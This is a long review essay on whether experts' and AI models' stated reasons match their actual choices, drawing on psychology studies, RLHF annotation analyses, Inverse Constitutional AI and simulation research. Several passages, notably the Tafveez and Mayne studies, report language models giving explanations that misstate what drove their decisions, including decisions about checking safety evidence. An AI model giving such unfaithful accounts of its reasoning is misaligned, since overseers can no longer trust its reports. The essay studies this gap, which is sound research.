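Experts may know their weights but be bad at putting them into numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, tested whether people could recognize their own weights. They showed people sets of fitted weights, one for each participant, and asked them to find their own. According to Harries, people succeeded much more often than chance would predict, both in this study and in an earlier one by the same researchers. They could also pick out their own stated weights.

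People may be able to pick out their own profile without knowing any weights, so recognising it may not show that they know more than they can express as points out of 100. Suppose there are 32 profiles and a doctor remembers only that she always looked at blood pressure and smoking. If four profiles give weight to both, she can guess among those four and be right 25% of the time, compared with about 3% if she guessed among all 32. Harries makes a related objection, that success depends on how similar the profiles are, and concludes that the recognition results don't show more self-knowledge than the stated weights do.

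*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that people have more limited insight into how they decide. In its first experiment, 32 GPs were no better at recognising the weights they had stated than the weights fitted to their decisions. In the second, 30 GPs chose which pieces of information to look at before each decision. The influence they claimed for each piece was similar to how often they had looked at it, but not to how much it had affected their decisions. The doctors may have remembered what they paid attention to and reported that as importance.

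If this holds for curators, their descriptions are better evidence of which features to include in a model than of how much weight to give each one. A curator who says she considers provenance probably does look at it, so leaving it out of the test would be a mistake. The researcher would still need the fitted weights to tell whether provenance changes her choices.

Ordinary explanations may convey more than a list of weights. Harries mentions an experiment by Ekegren in 1983 in which people explained their policies well enough for others to reproduce their judgments. In another, by Mathews and colleagues in 1989, people followed the explanations of someone who had learned a task by practice. They did better than chance and improved over time, but always did worse than their instructor.

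### How annotators rank principles

Chatbot developers could apply a similar test to their large collections of choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, asked which principles annotators favour when they choose between two replies. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from a project that had collected them from the public. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which reply in each pair better followed each principle, with the option of no preference.

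For any pair of replies, there are three possibilities:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different replies.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either reply.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. Where two principles conflict, they calculate how often the annotators side with each:

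supremacy of *c* over *c*′ = share of choices that agree with *c*, among pairs where *c* and *c*′ favour different replies

They then give each principle a priority, *w*, so that the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*(*c*) − *w*(*c*′)))) comes as close as possible to these shares. More frequent conflicts count for more. If one principle's priority is 1.1 higher than another's, for example, it should win about 75% of their conflicts. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with players instead of principles.

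The researchers applied this to two public collections of human choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs involved a conflict. In HH-RLHF, the annotators prioritized rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty most. Helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. No principle took priority in every conflict.

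The annotators went against a consensus in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrary" may be too strong a word. An annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles, and a single principle counts as a consensus if the other twenty favor neither reply. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some replies. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but only because the consensus came from its own judgments.

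They also compared annotators' rankings by counting the pairs of principles that two annotators put in a different order. On HH-RLHF, a reward model (a program trained to predict people's choices) that they built from Llama-3 8B differed from the human ranking on 14.3% of pairs, or about 30 of 210. A chatbot they trained using reward models of this kind differed on 71.2%. So a chatbot's priorities may differ from the human annotators' even when the reward models used to train it have learned those priorities well.

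The priorities have the same weakness as any weights fitted to correlated features. If avoiding racism and rejecting cruelty usually favour the same reply, each one's priority will partly reflect choices that depended on the other, because the supremacy formula uses only two principles at a time. The rankings also pool all the annotators' choices as if one person had made them.

More importantly, this is only half of the test, because Anthropic largely let its workers apply their own intuitions about harmlessness and nobody asked them to rank the 21 principles. To find out whether annotators know their own priorities, a researcher would have to collect each person's ranking and then compare it with a ranking fitted to that person's choices. PKU-SafeRLHF comes a little closer, because it includes separate judgments of which reply was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking fitted to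 the annotators' general preferences differed from the helpfulness ranking on 25.6% of pairs of principles and from the safety ranking on 32.1%. This may mean that helpfulness counted for more in their overall choices, but the margins of error, about four points each, are too large to be sure.

### Turning choices into written principles

All these methods require the researcher to choose the features or principles in advance, so they can't discover a criterion that nobody thought of. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from the choices instead. Their *Inverse Constitutional AI* reverses Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides a model's judgments. Given a set of choices, it looks for the constitution *c* that would best allow a language model *M* to reproduce them:

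maximise agreement(original choices, choices of *M* when given *c*), with at most *n* principles in *c*

Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. The method first shows a language model each pair along with the choice and asks for principles that could explain it. It groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one of the two texts or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method drops principles that produce more incorrect votes than correct ones or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and the top *n* become the constitution.

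The researchers first tried this on sets of 30 pairs built from three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often came close to those rules. The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of chatbot replies, each judged by four people. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 pairs, then used them to predict human choices on 65 new pairs. It matched those choices about as well as it did without any constitution. It already shared most of these preferences, so there was little room for improvement.

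A harder test used the same data with every choice reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. The extracted principles therefore carried information about the choices, at least when they went against the model's default choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so here, as in the experiment with nine experts, a poor result may be due to the model.

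A researcher could run the method on a curator's choices without showing it her description, then compare the extracted list with the criteria she described. If the extracted list includes "prefer work by established artists" and she never mentioned reputation, the difference is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that reputation is her real criterion. Findeis and colleagues call such a list, or constitution, a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the data, and different lists can fit the same choices equally well for several reasons.

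One problem is that criteria overlap in the data. Suppose a reviewer always chooses the more feasible of two proposals, and in 90 of 100 pairs that proposal is also the more clearly written. Feasibility is hard to judge, and if the language model gets it wrong in 15% of pairs, the true principle, "choose the more feasible", reproduces only 85% of her choices. If the model gets clarity wrong in just 2% of pairs, "choose the clearer" reproduces about 88%, and the method ranks the false principle higher.

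The language model's own preferences also fill in whatever the constitution leaves out. On the original AlpacaEval choices, the model did about as well with no constitution as with one. A vague principle such as "choose the better answer" could therefore score well without revealing anything about the people who made the choices. A fair comparison would subtract the model's score with no principles.

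The same behaviour can also have more than one accurate description. "Prefer short answers" and "avoid padding" may lead to identical choices in one set of replies, so which wording survives depends partly on the random choice within each group. The difference matters when an answer is long but has no padding. If two lists fit equally well, a researcher can use conflict pairs to decide between them, then test whether the remaining list predicts choices held back from the start.

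## Can the description predict choices it was not written to explain?

An expert who has just picked ten proposals can usually find something they have in common, so a description that fits her past choices may largely reflect hindsight. Predicting choices she hasn't made yet is harder. In a prediction test, a researcher gives her description to someone else and sees whether that person can predict her choices. Unlike the comparison of stated and fitted weights, this test doesn't require anyone to list the features in advance. In an intervention test, the researcher changes one feature of an item and asks her to choose again.

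### What to compare the description with

To run a prediction test, a researcher sets some items aside at random. The expert describes her criteria without seeing these items and chooses among them later. A person or language model then uses the description to predict each of those choices. The researcher also measures the expert's retest agreement, which was only 37.5% for the scores Lin's experts gave to business proposals.

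The reader's score means little by itself. As with the criteria of Lin's experts, the researcher has to compare it with the scores of readers who have either no description or one written by a colleague of the expert. The score of another reader, who has the expert's past choices but none of her words, shows what a learner could work out just by watching her. Each reader should be a different person, or a fresh session of the same model, because someone who has read a description can't then predict as if they hadn't.

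A developer may also want to test a reader who has both the past choices and the description. If that reader predicts no better than the reader who has only the choices, the learner gains nothing from the description on items like these, even if the description is true.

### A test with 40 pairs

Suppose a reviewer says she selects research proposals for novelty, but a researcher suspects she selects them for feasibility. The researcher holds out 40 pairs in which one proposal is more novel and the other more feasible. A reader who follows the reviewer's description predicts the more novel proposal every time. The reviewer chooses it in 24 pairs, so the description correctly predicts 60% of her choices.

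This figure is uncertain because there are so few pairs. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for percentages from small samples, is 45% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get 24 or more right about 13% of the time.

A true description wouldn't reach 100% either, because the reviewer sometimes slips. Suppose she gives the same answer to 80% of repeated pairs. Let *q* be the probability that she follows her real criteria on any one occasion. If her slips are independent and equally likely each time, she repeats an answer when she follows her criteria both times or slips both times:

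*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.8

This gives a *q* of about 0.89, so a perfect description would predict about 89% of her choices. That is higher than her retest agreement because a retest compares two of her choices, either of which could be a slip, while the prediction test compares only one of her choices with a slip-free prediction.

The ceiling depends on these assumptions. If she is certain about 60% of the pairs and decides the other 40% at random, she will still repeat herself 80% of the time, but a perfect description will predict only 80% of her choices. The retest figure is also an estimate, and if it came from 40 repeated pairs, the ceiling under the original assumptions could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. All of these ceilings are above 74%, the top of the interval for her description, so the description probably leaves out something important. But if she remembered her earlier answers,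 the retest would overstate her consistency and the estimated ceiling would be too high.

The result doesn't support the researcher's suspicion either. If the expert chose by feasibility alone, the description would have been right in only four or five of the 40 pairs, when she chose the less feasible proposal by mistake. She may weigh both qualities, or rely on a third that favours the novel proposal about half the time. The researcher would need about 200 conflict pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a description that is right 60% of the time from guessing.

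Including easy pairs would have hidden the problem. Suppose the researcher had added 160 pairs in which one proposal was both more novel and more feasible, and the reviewer chose that proposal in 142 of them (89%). The description would then have predicted 166 of 200 choices, or 83%, which seems good against a ceiling of 89%. But a reader who assumed that she always chose the more feasible proposal would have predicted almost as many, 79%.

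### Predicting decisions from a short conversation

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind with 388 people, most of them online workers. Each person had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three topics: which online articles they would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Some wrote a paragraph. Others responded to OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions or invented cases for them to judge. Everyone then made decisions about new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those decisions from what they had written.

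The researchers scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. On average, the conversations led to better predictions than no information did on all three topics, though for email addresses only the invented cases gave a statistically significant improvement. Conversations also led to better predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score rewarded speed. For articles, Li and colleagues also had some people mark real articles as interesting or not. GPT-4 predicted significantly better from five minutes of answers to open-ended questions than from five minutes of this marking.

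Predictions about valid email addresses were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than without them. This may be chance, but some people described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Those who wrote a paragraph about their article preferences rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases.

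The study didn't ask people to judge the same cases twice, so nobody can tell how close the predictions came to the best possible score. It also didn't have readers make predictions from another person's description. People could look back at their conversation while judging the new cases, which may have made their decisions fit it better. The researchers told them to go with their intuition if it differed from what they had said, but couldn't check whether they did. The study used a model from 2023, and a newer one might ask better questions or make better use of the answers.

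### Survey answers and choices about money

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured retest agreement in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. These included the dictator game, in which a player decides how much money to share with someone else. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the survey and the games.

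Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reported that, in the study's 2024 results, simulations based on the interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean the simulations got 85% of the answers right. On the same scale, simulations based only on demographic facts such as age and gender scored about 70%.

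A later revision of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures. The errors in the games are average distances from the person's choices on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower errors are better.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in the games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
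| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The simulations based on interviews matched people's survey answers 87% as often as the people themselves did when they retook the survey. Always giving the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual, would score 75% on that scale, so it is more useful to measure how much of the gap between 75% and 100% each simulation closed. Simulations based on interviews closed half of it, those that combined interviews with other survey answers closed two thirds, and those based on demographic facts closed only a twentieth.

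The interviews did not improve predictions in the games. None of these simulations predicted people's choices appreciably better than the average choice did. Simulations built from interviews or surveys also tracked differences between people less closely than those built from demographic facts, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 against 0.56. Stanford HAI had said the original simulations did well on the games, with a correlation of 66%.

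These results could mean that what people say in interviews predicts what they say elsewhere, but not what they do when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour under different incentives. However, the simulations also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did, with or without interviews, which is a fault in the model. The researchers also trained another model on other participants' responses to the same questions and games. Its error was 0.24 with interviews and surveys and 0.25 with demographic facts alone, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. The interviews may contain information about how people play that neither model could use.

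The participants weren't describing criteria for a particular kind of choice, and neither this study nor Li's tested experts on their own work. Still, the difference between the survey and the games is a reason to test a description on the kind of choice the learner will have to predict. A curator's description might predict how she rates imaginary paintings on a form but not which real paintings she buys on a limited budget.

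### What the reader already knows

A reader can also predict well without using the description. If most reviewers prefer clear proposals to confused ones, the reader will predict this whatever the description contains. Park and colleagues checked for this by building a generic simulation with no information about the person. Among 200 participants, simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Simulations built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%, so they reflected the individual and not only the model's general knowledge of people.

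The most careful controls come from recent research on language models that explain their own answers. Its numbers are not evidence of how well human experts know themselves, but researchers could use the same designs with people.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The reader, another model, saw one such question and the first model's answer. It then predicted the first model's answer about a similar patient, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

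(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

In the 40-pair example, if a reader without the description scored 50%, the reviewer's description would provide (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 20%, of the possible improvement. Replacing the 1 with her ceiling of 0.89 would raise this to about 26%.

The models' explanations provided a gain of 11% to 37%. To find out whether this came from self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Between 88% and 95% of the gain remained, depending on the family of models. So most of the benefit came from information another model could supply, although the models' own explanations were consistently slightly better. The equivalent test for an expert would replace the expert's explanation with one from a colleague who had made the same choice.

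The researchers also estimated a ceiling on prediction for two models by having them answer the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, a reader that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 78% of the possible improvement, compared with the 36% its explanations provided. The model's inconsistency therefore accounted for only part of the shortfall.

In some tasks, an explanation helps mainly by giving the reader information about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had models answer questions about a passage and asked a reader to predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Seeing Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the reader's accuracy in predicting that model's exact answers by 24.0 percentage points, and other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The reasoning probably helped partly by showing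 what the passage did or didn't contain, which is relevant to any model's answers. Explanations that models wrote after answering raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

The reader's ability also affects the result. In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked readers to predict models' answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker reader's accuracy by about 30 points but a stronger reader's by 15, because the stronger reader already predicted well without them. The improvement also depended on the kind of follow-up question. When the researchers added helpful facts to the questions, the stronger reader correctly predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, which left less room for improvement.

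A description that doesn't improve a well-informed reader's score may therefore still be true, like the reports about good grades in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. A developer deciding whether to collect descriptions should use the learner itself as the reader in the test, with all its existing knowledge. For testing whether an expert describes herself accurately, the most informative pairs are those where her description and the usual view of the field predict different choices.

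A researcher can check whether the reader is using the description by reversing a preference in it, for example by replacing "prefers novel work" with "prefers established work". If the predictions don't change, the reader is ignoring the description. The judging models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* mostly ignored the criteria when researchers reversed them.

### Changing one feature at a time

A description can also predict choices without naming the reason for them. If the more novel proposals usually come from famous laboratories, a reviewer who favours famous laboratories will seem to favour novelty. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, warns of a similar mistake with language models that predict and explain human decisions. A model might predict a choice well from patterns in the data and then add a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the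 person's decision. To rule this out, Wang argues, researchers have to specify the explanatory claim and look for evidence that would distinguish it from a rationalisation. If the claim is about certain features, they could test it by changing those features.

Suppose the reviewer says that she goes by novelty and never mentions laboratories. The researcher takes 40 pairs she has already judged and shows them again in three versions, spread over several weeks. In one version, nothing has changed. In another, the proposal she chose is less novel. In the last, it is just as novel but comes from a less famous laboratory. The results might look like this:

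| Change to the proposal she chose (invented data) | Times she switched to the other proposal |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8 of 40 |
| Less novel | 11 of 40 |
| Less famous laboratory | 24 of 40 |

The eight switches in the unchanged pairs come from her ordinary inconsistency, since her retest agreement is 80%. Lowering the novelty produced only three more switches than this, which could easily be chance, while changing the laboratory produced 16 more, which is very unlikely to be chance. Her description names novelty, which had little effect here, and leaves out the laboratory, which had a large effect. Without the unchanged pairs for comparison, someone might have read the 11 switches in the lowered-novelty pairs as proof that novelty mattered.

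*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) found a mismatch like this in four language models. The models had to decide whether to look at safety evidence before launching a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection, when looking might lose them points. They nearly always explained their decisions in terms of expected value, which depends on how likely a problem is and how serious it would be. Tafveez then took cases in which a model had decided not to look, changed one fact and asked again. Making the problem more serious changed 79% to 100% of these decisions, depending on the model. Raising its probability to 70% changed only 9% to 30% for three of the models and 66% for the fourth, Claude Opus 4.8.

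The models often cited probability even where it had little influence. They rarely mentioned the way the scenario presented the evidence, although this could change close decisions. Tafveez chose cases where the changes could matter, so the percentages show that a feature can change a decision, but not how often it generally would.

The same caution applies to experts. A reviewer who cares a great deal about novelty will still choose a less novel version of a proposal if it is otherwise far better than its rival. The test is most informative when the reviewer finds the original two proposals almost equally good and the changes are of similar size. For example, a slight loss of novelty is too small a change to compare fairly with a move from the field's most famous laboratory to an unknown one.

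It can be hard to change one feature of a case without changing others. Rewriting a proposal to make it less novel may also make it clearer or more feasible. Mayne and colleagues report that when they applied an earlier automatic editing method to breast cancer records, it produced patients with medically inconsistent details. They instead used real records that differed in one or two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but when two features differ, a changed answer doesn't show which one was responsible.

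One of their examples also shows why a single changed answer isn't enough evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Gender appears to have mattered more than the stated principle, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But each model answered each version only once, so random variation could explain part of the difference. With a model, a researcher can check this by repeating both versions many times. A human expert would soon recognise the case, and she might stick to her first answer to look consistent once she noticed that only the laboratory's name had changed. A researcher therefore has to mix the altered pairs with many other cases and can't repeat any of them often.

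### When asking for reasons changes the choice

The tests above assume that an expert's choices don't change when she describes her criteria. Wilson and Schooler (1991) found evidence against this in *Thinking Too Much*. In one experiment, students who analysed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings of the jams than students who didn't. In another, analysing their reasons also made students' choices of college courses agree less with expert opinion.

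One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Texture is easier to describe than an overall impression of a jam, so it may count for more once someone has to write down a reason. The students weren't experts on jam, and a curator with settled tastes might be harder to sway. But if a curator's skill has become automatic, replacing an impression with a reason might also do more harm to their choices.

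An experiment shows how large such an effect can be in language models. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer a survey as imaginary American residents. The questions included whether they would support affordable housing an eighth of a mile or two miles from home. Each model answered with a choice alone, a choice followed by a reason, and a reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often the choices in the last two formats matched the choices given alone, with 360 comparisons for each figure.

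| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

When the models gave a reason before choosing, 20.6% to 35.3% of their choices differed from those they made without giving a reason. Not all of this was due to the reasons, because the models' answers vary somewhat from run to run. Phi's choices differed 20.6% of the time even when it chose before explaining. Giving the reason before the choice, rather than after, lowered agreement with the no-reason choices by about 9 percentage points for Phi, 17 for Qwen and 34 for Gemma.

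The direction of the changes varied too. Qwen and Gemma became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi moved about equally often in each direction, so averaging Phi's answers would have hidden the effect. All three models mentioned distance more often when they gave the reason before their answer than after it. Cai and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the reasons caused the changed choices, and models may respond to a request for reasons quite differently from people.

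Explaining her choices may change how a human expert chooses, which could make her description look either worse or better than it is. If she gives reasons for each held-out choice, she may choose differently from how she would in her ordinary work, and a true description of that work will then fail the test. Or she may write that she values novelty, then pick novel proposals because she remembers writing it. The description will then pass, although it was false of her earlier choices.

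Li and colleagues looked for such a shift and found that people who had talked to GPT-4 made much the same decisions as people who had written a paragraph. But both groups had described their preferences before deciding, so the comparison can't show whether describing them affected the decisions. Testing that would require another group that made the decisions without describing anything.

With a single expert, a researcher can ask her for reasons on a random half of the pairs and later show her all the pairs again without asking for reasons. Suppose she repeats her choice in 80% of the pairs where she never gave a reason, but in only 60% of those where she did. With enough pairs, that would be evidence that giving reasons had changed some of her choices. The researcher can also set aside some choices the expert made before writing the description and check whether it predicts them as well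 as it predicts choices she made afterward.

The choices to use in the main test depend on the expert's job. A museum curator may buy paintings for years without explaining her purchases, so a learner meant to imitate her should be tested on choices she made without giving reasons. A grants officer who must justify every decision in writing makes all her choices at work with reasons in mind, so testing on choices she made without giving reasons would measure something she never does at work.

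## What should a learner do when words and choices disagree?

A manager who has hired programmers for twenty years says she looks for skill. Every applicant takes the same programming test. In 40 pairs, an applicant from one particular university scored slightly lower than an applicant from elsewhere, and she picked the lower scorer 30 times. A learner that draws up her shortlists could copy this preference, select for skill, as she says she does, or ask her about it. There are serious arguments for all three.

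### Going by what she does

A manager who says she hires for skill has to work with the people she chooses, so a bad choice hurts her, but she risks nothing by giving "skill" as her reason, and it sounds respectable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that economists built the theory of revealed preference on the promise that they could derive people's preferences directly from their choices. Many machine-learning systems are built on the same assumption.

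Choices can also reflect knowledge that an expert can't put into words. Suppose this university makes its students maintain a large program together for a year, which teaches them something the test doesn't measure. The manager may have seen its graduates settle in faster without turning this into a rule. A learner that ignored the university would lose part of what she had learned over twenty years.

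But she might make the same 30 choices if she had studied there herself and warmed to people who reminded her of it. A learner that copied her would repeat the bias for every vacancy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual models of choice leave out systematic mistakes, such as judging the same option differently when its wording changes. They prefer to treat many errors as the result of limited time and attention. A learner that does this gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer.

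The manager's final choice between two people she has interviewed for hours should therefore count for more than her quick first sift of 200 applications. If she favours the university in the sift but not in the final choice, haste is a likely explanation. If she favours it in both, she may know something relevant about its graduates or have a lasting bias, and her choices alone can't show which.

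### Going by what she says

The best argument for relying on descriptions is that people sometimes make choices they would disown. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied this with young American social media users. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't react to high-quality posts any more often than to low-quality ones.

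The researchers then interviewed 20 of them, who each built a news feed from 15 posts for an imaginary person. These feeds were less similar to a ranking by total engagement (the reactions the posts had originally received) than randomly ordered feeds were. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking. One participant had once liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts that they didn't want.

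The study doesn't show how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out the four people who didn't have one. They also acknowledge that the preferences people state may not be their true ones, though they think preferences stated after reflection come closer than behaviour does. Dividing coins is itself a choice, so the study mainly compares quick choices with slow ones. It therefore supports giving more weight to slow decisions, but not necessarily to words.

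Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they picked attention-grabbing posts by mistake. A learner that relied on those two people's choices would have got their values wrong.

An expert's words may be sincere but too vague to use. A learner told only "skill" would probably fall back on the test score. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) addresses this problem. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, being open is a practical requirement, while a setting that allows intimate conversation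 reflects something they value.

To find such criteria, they had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. When someone offered a slogan, the interviewer could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect, when the person had last lived by it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then summarised the person's answers as a short list of things to attend to. Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a list, including people who started with slogans like "Abortion is murder".

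A similar interview might get the manager to replace "skill" with "whether they can tell me what went wrong on their last project", which a learner could look for. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this form are somewhat harder to make up, because people learn what to pay attention to only by choosing that way regularly. In their trial, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, but this shows only that people endorsed the process. The researchers didn't check whether the lists predicted anyone's choices. What people attend to may also differ from what sways them. The British family doctors who rated their own cues seemed to report what they had looked at, whether or not it had changed their decisions. An interview about attention could therefore miss the university's influence on the manager if she hardly notices it.

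Another argument for using descriptions doesn't require them to be accurate. Some psychologists think that people's reasons usually don't cause their actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that reasons can still justify actions, and that a system meant to act on justified grounds can use them for that purpose. If the firm wants a shortlist it can defend to a rejected applicant, "skill" may be the right criterion even if it has never guided the manager's choices. But the learner would then be applying a standard, like the hospital's rubric, rather than predicting whom the manager would pick.

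### Asking her about it

If neither the manager's words nor her choices deserve priority in general, the obvious course is to ask her. She might say she didn't realize what she was doing and wants to stop. She might say the university's students spend a year on a shared project. Or she might say she wrote "skill" in guidance for weeding out people who can't program, and never meant it to rank two good programmers.

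In the last case the conflict largely disappears. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should treat its reward function as evidence about what its designers want, interpreted in the context in which they wrote it, because people usually write reward functions with particular situations in mind. In a new kind of situation, the machine should avoid taking risks based on a literal reading of the function.

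The manager's answer is another description, so it could be as wrong as the first. It is useful mainly because it may be easier to check. If she cares about the shared project, she should also favour applicants from other universities with similar projects, and she shouldn't favour graduates of this university who took a course without one. The firm could also look at how her past hires have performed, as rated by someone else. If graduates of this university do no better than colleagues with similar test scores, she is less likely to have noticed a skill the test misses.

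Sometimes the expert has no settled preference for the learner to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can have gaps in their preferences, where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good either. A reviewer who values both novelty and feasibility may never have decided how much of one she would give up for the other. If a learner makes her name an exchange rate, she will probably come up with one, but it won't explain her earlier choices.

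### Estimating how reliable the words are

A learner can also work out how much to trust descriptions from the record. In the earlier example, a reviewer kept writing "novelty" while choosing feasible proposals, and a learner that trusted her descriptions (0.95) more than her choices (0.8) became almost certain that she wanted novelty.

Now suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.2 that her descriptions carry no information, meaning that she is equally likely to write "novelty" or "feasibility" whatever she wants. The formula becomes:

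P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × P(choices | θ) × [0.8 × P(descriptions | θ, informative) + 0.2 × P(descriptions | uninformative)]

After ten rounds, only two explanations matter. If she wants novelty and her descriptions are informative, the calculation gives 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 0.00000005. If she wants feasibility and her descriptions are uninformative, it gives 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.00002. The second figure is more than 400 times the first. (The starting odds between novelty and feasibility are even, so they cancel out.)

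| Rounds of "novelty" with a feasible choice | Belief in feasibility if the learner always trusts descriptions | Belief in feasibility if the learner may discount them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.998 |

A modest initial doubt is therefore enough to reverse the result. The learner also ends up 99.8% sure that her descriptions carry no information.

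But this works only because the learner assumes that her choices reflect what she wants. Suppose the reviewer really does want novel research but loses her nerve in front of the committee and picks the safe proposal every time. The record is the same, so the numbers in the table are too. The learner assigns a 99.8% probability to her wanting feasibility and treats a true description as noise. It can't conclude that her choices are misleading, because it allows only for the descriptions to be useless.

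Allowing for both doesn't solve the problem, because the result still depends on numbers the developer chose. If the learner also starts with a probability of 0.2 that her choices carry no information, its belief in feasibility is 0.15 after ten rounds and 0.03 after twenty. Her words and choices have both been perfectly consistent, but the learner expects good descriptions to be more consistent than good choices, so it treats her descriptions as the informative source. If it assumed the same consistency of 0.8 for both, its belief would stay at 0.5 however many rounds she completed.

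Testing the description on held-out choices wouldn't help either, since the test counts those choices as correct. The learner needs a different kind of evidence. If the reviewer picks novel proposals when she decides without the committee, a learner that estimates the reliability of her public and private choices separately can work out whether her description or her public choices are unreliable. The firm in the hiring example could use its records of how the people it hired performed.

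### Using written reasons to correct the choices

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, give priority to written reasons over choices. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. If a choice came from weighing values, those values should therefore appear in the explanation.

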